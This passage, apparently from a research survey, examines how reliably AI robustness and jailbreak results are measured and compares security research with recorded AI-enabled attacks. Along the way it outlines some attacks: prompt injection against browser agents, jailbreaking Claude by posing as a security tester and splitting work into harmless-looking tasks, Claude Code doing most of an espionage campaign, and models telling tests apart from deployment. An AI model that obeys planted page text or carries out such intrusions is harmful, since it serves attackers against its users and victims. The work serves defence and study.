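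Outsiders sometimes test a product without being asked. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation specific to Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, and no commissioned third-party testing of it, although Perplexity has published research on defending against prompt injection. In 2025, independent security researchers showed that Comet could treat text on a malicious web page as commands, and that a specially written web address could extract data from services connected to Comet. A product that attracts less interest might have the same weaknesses without anyone reporting them.

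The index describes the market on 31 December 2025. Developers have released many agents since then, and some of those in the index may now have better documentation.

### Tests that remain unpublished

A missing report doesn't prove that nobody ran a test. Companies may keep results private to avoid helping attackers or because the results are embarrassing. Researchers may leave an experiment out of a paper to save space. Staufer and colleagues allowed for this by writing "none found" where they found no information and "none" only where they could confirm that something was absent. They also gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23% responded at all, and companies gave substantive comments on only 4 of the 30 agents.

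Unpublished tests are unlikely to be very common, because fewer than three in ten participants in Grosse and colleagues' 2022 survey reported knowledge of adversarial machine learning. Someone without this knowledge could still run a ready-made test or hire a specialist, but would first have to know that the problem exists. Awareness has probably improved since the survey, because chatbots have made jailbreaks widely known.

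Reviewers could directly measure the share of published papers that test models against attack without much work. They could draw 100 papers at random from all those that propose a detector or a medical model in a given year, and record whether the researchers ran no robustness test, tested only accidental changes, or tested against a deliberate attacker. A sample of that size would be enough to distinguish a field where one paper in twenty includes an attack test from one where half do.

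## How reliable are published robustness results?

Lists of papers on adversarial examples now hold more than 16,000 entries, but many of the results are less certain than they look. A test shows only that a model withstood the attacks the researchers tried, and a better attack can overturn the result. Researchers who study image classifiers have learned to expect this and share a common test, so their best figures are fairly trustworthy. Language models have no equivalent test, and measurement errors distort claims about both attacks and defences.

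### Robust accuracy and its bounds

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, compare image classifiers by their robust accuracy, which allows for the worst permitted change to each input. If Δ is the set of permitted changes and there are *n* test inputs, then

robust accuracy = (1/*n*) × Σᵢ min over *δ* in Δ of **1**[*f*(*x*ᵢ + *δ*) = *y*ᵢ]

The term **1**[…] is 1 if the model's answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and the minimum picks out the worst change in Δ.

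Results are comparable only if everyone uses the same set Δ. The usual test for image models uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as cats and ships. Each pixel has three colour values between 0 and 255, and the attacker may change each value by at most 8.

Nobody can try every permitted change, and Croce and colleagues note that calculating robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for a single-layer network, so no known method can do it efficiently in general. Researchers instead estimate upper and lower bounds. In the following invented example, a model classifies 100 images.

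| Measurement | Images still correct, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No attack | 90 |
| Weak attack | 75 |
| Strong attack | 45 |
| Worst permitted change (true robust accuracy) | 40 |
| Mathematical proof that no permitted change works | 25 |

Testing a model with an attack gives an upper bound on the model's robustness. If a strong attack fools the model on 45 of the 90 images the model would otherwise get right, the model is certainly not robust on those 45, and anyone can confirm this by running it on the altered images. The model may be robust on the other 45, or the attack may have missed changes that a better attack could find, which would lower the measured robustness.

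Certification gives a lower bound on a model's robustness. One method calculates, layer by layer, a range that contains every value the network could produce for any permitted change to the image. If the correct class has the highest score throughout that range, no attack within the limit can succeed. But the calculated ranges are usually wider than the real ones, so the method fails to certify many images that are robust.

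The proven lower bound on a model's robust accuracy can be close to the upper bound found by attacking it. On Croce and colleagues' RobustBench leaderboard, one certified model has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24%, and the standard attacks reduce its accuracy to 32.64%, so the true figure must lie between the two. However, the model classifies only 44.73% of ordinary images correctly. The models with the highest scores against attack have no comparable proof, so their scores are only upper bounds.

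### Weak tests and adaptive evaluation

Many attacks on image models use the gradient, which measures how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's output. If a defender adds a step that rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 32, a tiny change to a pixel usually disappears in the rounding, so the gradient is zero and gives the attacker no guidance. The attack fails, and the defender reports high robust accuracy.

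The adversarial examples still exist. A change of up to 8 can push many values across a rounding boundary, and the right combination may still fool the model. An evaluator who knows about the rounding can calculate the gradient as if that step were absent, and the attack may then work again. Testing a defence with attacks designed for it, not only standard ones, is called *adaptive evaluation*. It is more realistic because a determined attacker will also study the defence.

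Researchers adopted adaptive evaluation after many defences had failed. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) set out principles for rigorous testing and advised researchers to first consider why they were evaluating a defence, since an attacker's aims and methods depend on the application. Weak evaluations continued, however. Croce and colleagues cite a study in which Tramèr and colleagues broke several defences whose inventors had already tried adaptive tests but used attacks that were too weak.

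At the lower end of the leaderboard, four defences from 2019 and 2020 have robust accuracies between 0% and 1.35%, about the same as the 0% of an ordinary model with no defence. Two of the four appeared at the leading conferences ICCV and ICLR, so peer review did not catch their weakness.

### A standard test for image models

Adaptive evaluation takes time and skill, and two evaluators may design attacks of very different strength. Croce and colleagues therefore chose AutoAttack as a standard minimum test. It runs four attacks in sequence, none of which needs adjustment by hand. Three use gradients, and the fourth uses only the model's outputs. Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier attacks failed on, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail. For almost all the models they examined, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported.

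Croce and colleagues excluded three kinds of model from their test: those whose gradients are generally zero, those that behave randomly, and those that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image. Such designs often defeat standard attacks without making the model much more robust. The exclusions could also keep out a good defence, a risk that Croce and colleagues accepted to get reliable scores.

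AutoAttack can still overstate robustness, so the leaderboard also lists each model's lowest figure from any known test and ranks the models by it. The next table compares four models that each add a defence to an existing robust model. Three of them add MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the values that a network computes internally.

| Added defence | Images | Original model | With the addition, AutoAttack | With the addition, tailored attack |
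|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable neural ODE (2021) | CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse (2024) | CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse (2024) | CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse (2024) | CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Under AutoAttack alone, all four models with additions scored between 1 and 5 percentage points higher than their originals. Under the tailored attacks, all four scored lower than their originals, including the one on RobustBench's list for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. This removes the reported gains but doesn't prove that the additions do harm, because every score is an upper bound and later attacks may lower the originals' scores too.

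Superseded robustness figures can stay in use. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) ranks models by AutoAttack score and still describes the 75.28% model as the most robust on CIFAR-10.

### Progress since 2018

The table gives the best entry from each year with a new record, based on the April 2026 copy of the leaderboard. It uses the lowest known robust accuracy for each entry.

| Year | Accuracy on ordinary images | Robust accuracy |
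|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The record rose by almost 22 points from 2018 to 2020, and by less than 8 over the next four years. The list has no entries from after 2024. In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* reported that the model by Bartoldson and colleagues was still in first place.

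These gains are real progress, because all the models were tested under the same limit on pixel changes and against at least the same standard attacks. But they have taken a lot of training data. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their model with 300 million additional synthetic images, while CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. Small changes to the pixels still make the model misclassify about one in five of the images it would otherwise classify correctly.

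A robustness score also doesn't show how much a defence reduces accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones and found that papers rarely report this difference. For 41 CIFAR-10 models with an ordinary counterpart of exactly the same architecture, the robust version was on average 7.9 points less accurate on unaltered images. Comparing them with the best ordinary model of any architecture would exaggerate the accuracy lost to robust training, since part of that gap comes from differences in architecture.

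Robustness to small pixel changes is also a narrow goal. Croce and colleagues call it necessary but not sufficient, because a model that withstands such changes could still fail on a rotated image or a sticker.

### Why language models are harder to measure

*Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers working on the robustness of language models study problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the older ones, which were also unsolved. Nicholas Carlini, who compiled the list of papers on adversarial examples, co-wrote the paper with three other researchers.

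Researchers have not agreed on a Δ, the set of permitted attacks, for language models. A jailbreak can be a text of any length, in any language, spread over any number of turns. If the model's weights are public, the attacker can also retrain it. Limiting attackers to small changes makes sense for images because replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog is not an attack. But a language model should withhold instructions for a bomb however the user phrases the request, so there is no natural reason to allow the attacker some phrasings and not others.

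Without an agreed Δ, robust accuracy is undefined and cannot be certified. Researchers even disagree about what counts as an attack. For example, a model that repeats harmful text at a user's request produces harmful output, but it gives the user nothing they didn't already have.

The worst input is also harder to find for text than for images. Pixel values can be changed gradually, but a word has to be replaced with another word, so gradients are much less useful. Rando and colleagues note that people often found stronger attacks on language models than automated methods did. The strength of a test may therefore depend on who tried to attack the model.

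Many researchers test defences on a fixed set of old prompts that worked against earlier models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes this as worse than the practice in adversarial machine learning a decade earlier. In the same paper, defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection failed when tested with attacks adapted to them.

Companies also update their models during the research without announcing every change, and may add filters that outsiders can't see. If a jailbreak stops working, the model may have become more robust, or the company may have blocked that particular prompt. Another team can't repeat the original experiment to find out. Researchers can avoid this problem by using models with published weights, but some experiments are still expensive. To measure the effect of a backdoor properly, they would train the same model with and without the poisoned data, and one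 training run for a large model can cost millions of dollars.

Tests may also fail to represent normal use. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real deployment, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be.

Rando and colleagues also discuss the objection that researchers should study unlimited attackers because real attackers obey no artificial limit. They accept that demonstrating a real vulnerability is useful even if the harm is hard to measure, but for scientific progress they recommend narrower, precisely defined problems. For example, a test that allowed attackers to add only a prefix of fixed length would let researchers compare defences, much as the limit of 8 does for images. Failing such a test would show that a chatbot is unsafe, although a chatbot that passed could still be unsafe.

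### What attack success rates leave out

Instead of robust accuracy, researchers usually report the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that get the model to do what the attacker wants. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, examined 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys and counted 20 that assessed attacks by this rate alone. They propose also measuring whether an attack works consistently, whether it transfers to other models, and how much it costs. For a defence, they measure its cost, its effect on ordinary tasks and the relative reduction in successful attacks:

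defence success rate = (rate without the defence − rate with it) / rate without it

The effect on ordinary tasks matters because a model that refuses every request would have a perfect defence success rate and be useless.

The same defence can work well on one model and fail on another. Xu and colleagues tested a safety reminder added to a model's standing instructions. The reminder's success rate against attacks that use persuasion was 94% on a Llama model and 1% on a Mistral model. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found a similar contrast for a defence that paraphrases the user's input. With this defence, attack success fell from 45% to 5% on a Llama model but rose from 50% to 60% on a Mistral model. The Mistral figure is provisional because it comes from a judge that applies simple rules.

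A low average success rate across attacks can obscure how well the strongest attack works. Xu and colleagues ran 13 attacks on ten models released from 2023 to 2025. The average success rate was 59.2% against GPT-3.5-Turbo and 16.8% against the newer o1-mini. However, the most successful attack on o1-mini worked 68.5% of the time, and an attacker can choose that one. Newer models were not always more resistant, as the average was 61.8% against Qwen3-235B, released in 2025.

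Two success rates may not even measure the same thing. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, compare the problem to a medical trial that sets two-year survival under one treatment against three-year survival under another. In jailbreak research, one team may allow a single attempt per request while another allows many and counts the best. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

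1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

An attack that works 2% of the time would have a reported success rate of 2% if researchers try each request once, and about 64% if they make 50 independent attempts and count any success. Both figures can be correct, but the higher one doesn't show a better attack or a weaker model. A fair comparison would use the same number of attempts, the same harmful requests and the same definition of success.

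### Unreliable judges

It is easy to check whether an attack on an image classifier succeeded, because the classifier's answer either matches the correct label or doesn't. Checking a jailbreak requires reading the response and deciding whether it is harmful. People are too slow to do this for thousands of responses, so most researchers use another language model or a trained classifier.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared such judges' decisions with the majority decisions of human readers on 596 responses. *Precision* is the share of responses a judge marks as harmful that people also consider harmful. *Recall* is the share of responses people consider harmful that the judge also marks as harmful.

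| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 |
| Three general language models | 0.81 to 0.94 | 0.06 to 0.65 |

A judge's recall divided by its precision gives the number of attacks it would label successful for each one that people label successful. For every 100 successes according to people, the classifier would label about 117, and the language model with the lowest recall would label about 7. A paper could therefore present the same model as highly vulnerable or almost completely secure, depending on which judge it used.

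A judge can also inflate a particular defence's score. Rando and colleagues point out that if a defence uses a filter similar to the judge, both may miss the same harmful responses. The defence then scores almost perfectly, even though harmful text still gets through.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four automated judges on responses from four open models under five kinds of attack, using 6,642 human labels. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. The sample was unusually hard because people labelled only responses that another automated judge had already marked as harmful, which excluded the obvious refusals that most judges would handle well. The result is still worrying because these harder cases determine how high a reported attack success rate is.

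### Overstated attacks

Many of the attacks in *A Coin Flip for Safety* appeared more successful than they were because the judge made mistakes. This especially helped attacks that generate many responses and keep the one the judge scores as most harmful, since each extra response is another chance for a mistake. Suppose a model never produces anything harmful, but the judge wrongly marks 1 response in 1,000 as harmful. If these mistakes are independent, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of an apparent success. With 10,000 attempts, the maximum in the study, an apparent success is almost certain.

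A response that people label as harmful may still be useless to a criminal. The labellers in that study judged whether the response was an attempt to comply, not whether its instructions would work, so a program that doesn't run could count as a successful attack. This method is reasonable for testing whether a model refuses, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous the responses are.

Evaluations of privacy attacks have a different problem. To test membership inference, researchers need records that were in the training data and records that were not, with no other systematic difference between them. Companies rarely publish the training data of language models, so some researchers collected the second group afterwards. Rando and colleagues warn that this can produce misleading results. If the second group consists of newer articles, for instance, a program could separate the groups by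 the events they mention, without using the model.

Zhang argues that researchers generally hold attacks to a lower standard than defences. An attack paper can succeed by breaking one version of one model under favourable conditions, but reviewers expect a defence to work across many models, datasets and attackers. One example is gradient inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from the updates that participants send during federated learning. It often works best when each update comes from a single record, but updates usually combine many records.

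Researchers can correct some of these errors with little work. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of its positive decisions that are correct. With a precision of 0.5, a reported rate of 60% becomes 30%. This corrects for false successes but not for missed ones. If people also label a random sample of the responses the judge rejected, researchers can estimate the judge's recall and divide by that as well. With a recall of 0.75, the corrected rate in this example would be 40%.

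## Does research attention match the attacks that occur?

Research attention only partly matches the attacks on record. In the cases that companies and governments reported in 2025 and 2026, attackers mainly used AI to write malware, deceive people and automate break-ins, and researchers study all three. Among attacks on models, evasion has by far the most papers but few recorded incidents. The largest reported incident was an attempt to copy a model, a type of attack that researchers study much less than evasion. These comparisons are rough because nobody counts all kinds of attack in the same way and some attacks on models leave no trace.

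### What attackers ask a language model to do

The most detailed tally of AI-enabled attacks comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised each account's actions and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, the public catalogue of attackers' techniques, which gave 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

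| What the account used AI for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Writing malware | 67% |
| Disguising files or code | 65% |
| Collecting data from a victim's computer | 56% |
| Weakening the victim's security software | 55% |
| Moving from one computer to another inside a network | 6.5% |

Most of these attackers used AI to prepare their tools, and few used it to find their way around a network they had entered. But from the first half of the year to the second, the use of AI to find accounts inside a victim's systems rose by 8.9%, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6%.

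Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score, which combines the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible damage. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% to 56%. They acknowledge that better detection may explain some of this increase.

The tally doesn't show that AI-written malware is more common than AI-written phishing. Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to identify the techniques, and someone who spends weeks developing malware leaves more detail than someone who asks for one email. About 80% of the accounts used Claude Code, a programming tool, so writing code was likely to come first. Anthropic also classes scams and fraud separately, so many people who used Claude to deceive others may be missing from the 832 accounts.

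### Fraud

OpenAI's threat reports contain more about fraud, but they describe individual cases and give no totals by category. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) summarises two cases from February. In one, scammers advertised a fake dating service to men in Indonesia, moved them to Telegram, and persuaded them to make larger and larger payments for "missions". In the other, scammers posed as law firms and US authorities and offered to recover money for victims, who paid upfront fees but never received the money.

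The dating scammers used ChatGPT to write advertisements, translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian workers, and write internal reports that estimated how much each target would pay. Their messages suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time. Most of the phishing experiments in earlier sections measured how many people clicked on a link or entered data. Such experiments can't show how much a gang gains from automating translation and record-keeping, which may let it handle more victims even if each message is no more persuasive.

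OpenAI has continued to find operations of this kind. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* describes one that the company disrupted in Cambodia in August 2026, which included romance fraud, fake investments and scammers posing as police. However, the reports vary in subject. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, is about two propaganda campaigns, so case counts across reports would partly reflect what OpenAI chose to publish.

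### Attacks that AI largely carries out

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into computer systems, and attributed the campaign to the Chinese state. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, and Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data. In one example, Claude took one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

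The group targeted about 30 organisations, but Anthropic confirmed only a few successful intrusions. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery, so the attackers had to check its results.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations from December 2025 to August 2026, describes similar methods among criminals, state-sponsored groups and individuals. In most of the cyber operations, AI carried out or coordinated the attack. A Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware and, if so, rewrite it until it went undetected. In another case, agents did nearly all the work of stealing sign-in tokens, which can give access to an account without its password, from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

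Anthropic describes these cases as its most notable and novel, not as typical misuse, so they show what attackers can do with AI but not how often they do it.

In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced a marked increase since September in attacks with autonomous penetration-testing tools, which companies normally use to test their own defences. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, the tools search for systems exposed to the internet and try lists of weak passwords, and some of the attacks led to intrusions or disrupted organisations' work. The weaknesses were not new, but AI can find in minutes weaknesses that might have gone unnoticed for years.

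The NCSC's announcement doesn't include the number of AI-enabled attacks, and the figures in its annual review combine attacks with and without AI. According to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks from September 2025 to August 2026, helped with 337 of them, and classed 80 as nationally significant. That period ended just before the increase that the NCSC announced in November, so the review can't show how large the increase was.

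The annual review is more useful for showing how attackers get in. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began with phishing, misuse of a valid account, or an attack on a public-facing application or a remote service. Phishing therefore remains a major threat, but the review doesn't break down the 88% by route or by whether the attacker used AI. The law firm Mishcon de Reya cites another sign that technical attacks are growing. In Verizon's data breach report, 31% of breaches began with a software vulnerability, up from 20% the year before. AI may have contributed to the rise, but this figure doesn't separate attacks that used it either.

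### What experts expected

Expert judgement can cover attacks that incident records miss. *The Threat of Offensive AI to Organizations* (Mirsky, Demontis and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 35 experts, 16 from academia and 19 from industry and government, about 32 AI capabilities collected from the literature. Their employers included MITRE, Microsoft, Google and Airbus. Each expert answered 204 questions in 30 to 60 minutes.

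The experts rated each capability from 1 to 7 on four aspects:

- *P*, profit: how much an attacker gains by using AI instead of another method
- *A*, achievability: how easily an attacker can use AI for the purpose
- *D*, defeatability: how easily a defender can detect or prevent the attack
- *H*, harm: how much damage the attack can do

Mirsky and colleagues rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and combined them:

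threat = *H* × ½(*P* + *A*) / *D*

A threat counted as significant if its score was above 1. A capability with *H* = 0.8, *P* = 0.8, *A* = 0.6 and *D* = 0.5 has a score of 0.8 × 0.7 / 0.5 = 1.12, so it is significant. If the experts thought it slightly easier to defend against and set *D* at 0.6, its score would fall to 0.93. The number of significant threats, 19 of the 32, therefore depends heavily on small differences of opinion.

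Impersonation, for example with a cloned voice, ranked first, and spear phishing, which is phishing tailored to a particular person, ranked second. Third place is unclear because the text lists the theft of AI models third, while the chart of threat scores lists mass phishing third and model theft eighth. Eighth seems more likely for model theft, since academics ranked it tenth and the other experts left it out of their top ten.

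The academics' and the other experts' top tens shared six capabilities. Four were forms of social engineering: impersonation, spear phishing, mass phishing and building fake personas. The other two were finding software vulnerabilities and collecting public information about a target. The two groups agreed less about attacks on models. Academics ranked fooling biometric systems, such as face recognition, second, but the other experts didn't have it in their top ten. Mirsky and colleagues suggest that academics know more about the weaknesses of these models, and that few organisations rely on biometric security.

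The ranking also changed between versions. The 2021 preprint of *The Threat of Offensive AI to Organizations* classed 24 of 33 capabilities as significant and ranked exploit development as the most threatening category. The published version ranked social engineering first and exploit development third. The ranking is good evidence that experts took social engineering seriously, but weak evidence about the exact order of the threats.

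Mirsky and colleagues thought AI was not mature enough to run attacks without human supervision. They reasoned that attackers know little about a target's network and so would have to train and test their AI elsewhere, and that a large model installed inside the network would be easy to notice.

General-purpose language models have largely removed this obstacle. An attacker doesn't need to train one for a particular network or install it there. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude Code ran on a computer equipped with ordinary hacking tools, used them to send commands, and decided what to do next from the results. AI therefore no longer needs close supervision for the detailed work of an attack. People still chose the campaign's targets and decided which data to keep, but Anthropic estimated that this was only 10% to 20% of the total effort.

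Their forecast about the stages of an attack was more accurate. They expected AI incidents to increase at the start of attacks, when attackers prepare, and at the end, when they do damage such as altering records. Preparation dominates among Anthropic's 832 accounts, but the final stage makes up only 2.8% of the observations.

In 2025, the NCSC expected the most important development by 2027 to be AI that helps attackers find and exploit software flaws. The attacks it reported in November 2026 were simpler, because many relied on weak passwords and exposed systems. Its latest annual review fits those attacks better. According to Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*, the NCSC now considers AI more likely to speed up and expand existing methods than to find new vulnerabilities.

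### Recorded attacks on models

The largest recorded attacks on models are attempts to copy them. A developer can send a capable model millions of questions and train a cheaper one on the answers. This is called *distillation*, and it is a form of model extraction if the capable model's owner hasn't agreed to it. Süddeutsche Zeitung's *KI-Firma Anthropic* reports that Anthropic accuses seven Chinese laboratories of doing this to Claude and attributes the largest campaign to people linked to Alibaba. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges from over 3,500 accounts between May and July 2026, or about 43,000 per account.

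This information comes from a company with a commercial interest in stopping its competitors. But the number of exchanges is large enough that extraction is clearly happening outside the laboratory. Distillation was also the only kind of misuse in Anthropic's September report that involved its most capable models.

Criminals have also used prompt injection, but there are only individual cases and no total. Anthropic lists it among the methods of opportunistic criminals, who use it against software such as LiteLLM and OpenClaw that connects language models to other services. Fingerprint's *6 takeaways from Anthropic's Threat Intelligence Report for fraud and risk teams* (2026) describes a fraudster who used prompt injection against an AI company's automated testing system and stole keys that give access to several providers' models. By contrast, researchers carried out the 2025 attacks on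 Perplexity's browser agent to demonstrate the problem.

ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK* quotes a 2025 assessment in which the NCSC warned that prompt injection could already help attackers get from an AI system into the wider systems connected to it.

Attacks that reports describe as AI-enabled can include jailbreaks. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign jailbroke Claude by claiming to work for security companies testing their clients' defences, and by splitting the work into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. A tally that lists the campaign only as an AI-enabled attack would leave out this jailbreak.

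ATT&CK mainly describes what attackers do to conventional computer systems. MITRE's companion catalogue for attacks on AI systems, ATLAS, includes case studies. Some are real incidents, but others are exercises in which researchers attacked a system to show that it was possible, such as the universal evasion of Cylance's malware detector. Because some of the cases are research, their number is a poor measure of how often criminals attack models and can't serve as an independent check on research attention.

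### Why incident counts mislead

An attack appears in the right row of an incident table only if someone notices it, reports it and classifies it correctly:

recorded incidents = attacks × share noticed × share reported × share classified correctly

The shares of attacks that are noticed and reported differ greatly between categories. Suppose there are 1,000 frauds and 1,000 successful evasion attacks. If victims notice 80% of the frauds and report a quarter of those, 200 frauds are on record. If defenders notice 5% of the evasion attacks and report a fifth of those, only 10 are on record. The table would show 20 times as many frauds as evasion attacks, even if every incident were classified correctly.

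Fraud victims usually notice eventually that their money is gone. Many report it to a bank or the police, although others are too embarrassed. When an attacker evades a detector, the owner gets no alert. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until it receives the trigger. Membership inference can consist of ordinary-looking questions, so the people whose data it reveals may never find out.

A company that discovers its model was manipulated has reasons to keep quiet, such as protecting its reputation and not helping other attackers. Even if it reports the incident, it may not mention the attack on the model. For example, if an attacker rewords an email to get past an AI filter and an employee then gives away a password, the company will probably report the incident as phishing.

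Model extraction takes many queries, which pass through the owner's servers, so it is easier to detect. This may partly explain why it is prominent among recorded attacks. Someone who copied a model from a chip's electromagnetic signals would leave no suspicious accounts for the owner to find.

AI-enabled attacks are hard to count for a different reason. Victims can seldom tell whether a person or a language model wrote a message, so police and bank records can't reliably separate the two. AI companies can see the requests, but often not what happened afterwards. Guru and colleagues designed their score so that someone who develops working malware can score high even if there is no known victim. Their figure of 560 therefore counts accounts that used AI to write malware, not successful attacks.

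AI companies also see only the use of their own products. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reports, citing the NCSC's announcement, that attackers combine their tools with cheap open models or buy access from illegal resellers. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer doesn't need an account that Anthropic or OpenAI could ban. If attackers moved from commercial models to open ones, the companies' counts would fall even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

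Attackers' own figures are no more reliable. The Indonesian dating scammers claimed to earn thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not confirm this.

Official bodies could correct some of these problems by asking on their incident forms whether there is evidence that the attacker used AI and whether the attack made a model fail. The form should allow "unknown" as an answer. A phishing email that evaded an AI filter would then be recorded as a model failure as well as phishing, though unnoticed attacks would still be missing.

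### Papers and incidents compared

The table combines research figures from earlier sections with figures for real attacks. An empty cell means there is no usable figure, not that there were no attacks. The numbers in the last column have different units, so they can't be ranked.

| Category | Research volume | Recorded attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Social engineering and phishing | 21 of Patria and colleagues' 30 studies | Hundreds of targets at a time in one scam |
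| Impersonation with synthetic media | 4 of the 30 studies | |
| Malware and ransomware | 5 of the 30 studies | 560 banned accounts that used AI to write malware |
| Service disruption | 2 of the 30 studies | |
| Automated attack campaigns | 2 of the 30 studies; 81 papers on penetration testing with language models | About 30 organisations targeted in one campaign |
| Evasion | At least 172 attack papers; more than 13,000 entries on Carlini's list, including defences | 100 altered phishing pages among 4,600 that a detector was unsure about |
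| Poisoning and backdoors | At least 50 attack papers | |
| Model extraction | At least 76 attack papers | More than 151 million exchanges from over 3,500 accounts |
| Membership inference | At least 64 attack papers | |
| Prompt injection | Mentioned in 192 of 932 papers on language model security | |
| Jailbreaks | Mentioned in 712 of the same 932 papers | |

The clearest mismatch is that evasion has far more papers than model extraction, although the largest recorded campaign was an extraction campaign. Much of the research on evasion also concerns small changes to images, while the recorded evasion attacks used simple methods such as cropping and blurring. Evasion could still do more harm than extraction, because the known losses from extraction are commercial, whereas someone who evades a malware detector could shut down a hospital.

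Patria and colleagues found few studies of automated attacks in research on security awareness. Anthropic's cases and the NCSC's announcement support their view that the field should pay more attention to the subject. Technical researchers have studied automated attacks much more, but only two of the 81 papers on penetration testing are about defence, even though organisations now face attackers who use automated tools.

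Research attention to phishing roughly matches the incidents. Phishing is the most studied threat in Patria and colleagues' sample, the experts ranked it near the top, and it remains one of the main ways into large organisations. It is unclear whether research on *AI-enabled* phishing is in proportion, because nobody knows how many phishing messages AI writes. The 8.6% fall among Anthropic's accounts doesn't settle this, since phishers may have moved to other models.

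Malware appears under-researched relative to its place in Anthropic's tally, but this comparison is unreliable. Patria and colleagues selected studies about people's awareness, and Guru and colleagues selected accounts with detailed technical activity. Both choices widen the apparent gap.

Jailbreaks appear in almost four times as many papers as prompt injection. Without incident totals for either, we can't tell whether that ratio matches how often the attacks occur. The recorded cases show that both matter outside the laboratory.

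The evidence is weakest for poisoning and membership inference. Attackers have tried to poison Gmail's spam filter, but there is no recent count of such attempts. At least 64 papers cover membership inference attacks, but the table lists no incidents. Criminals may be ignoring these attacks, or the attacks may be succeeding unnoticed, and incident records can't distinguish between the two.

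## Why is coverage uneven?

Coverage is probably uneven for several reasons. The researchers who study users, those who study computer systems and those who study models mostly work separately. Some attacks take far fewer resources to study than others, and companies decide who may test the most widely used models. Attacks may also be easier to publish than defences. The evidence is strongest for the limits on access, which companies' own rules and agreements document. It is weaker for publication rewards, where the support is mostly argument, and weakest for funding.

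### Separate research communities

Human-factors researchers study how people respond to threats, security researchers study how attackers break into systems, and machine learning researchers study models. Each group has its own conferences and vocabulary, so a search for "security awareness" finds few papers on poisoning. A medical researcher who writes about "robustness" often means that a model still works with a different scanner.

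Separation can also leave real gaps, because some questions need more than one kind of expertise. For example, testing whether a course on data poisoning leads engineers to protect their models better requires knowing both how poisoning works and how to run an experiment on people.

Zhang, who has the best data on these communities, found about two attack papers for every defence paper at security venues but nearly equal numbers at AI venues. Zhang suggests that each community's norms affect what it publishes. In computer vision, where attack papers outnumber defence papers by an especially wide margin, adversarial examples became a central way to expose models' weaknesses, while defences often struggled to remain credible. These figures show that the communities publish different mixes of work, but not that their separation causes gaps. Citations would be more direct evidence, since awareness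 researchers would be unlikely to pick up questions from work on attacks against models if they almost never cited it.

A team with expertise in both cybersecurity and AI agents can find attacks that combine software flaws with weaknesses in the agent. In July 2025, such a team from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) looked for weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the team found two conventional software flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections. A team that knew only conventional security might have dismissed them, but the CAISI team combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent. The combination worked about half the time, and could let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

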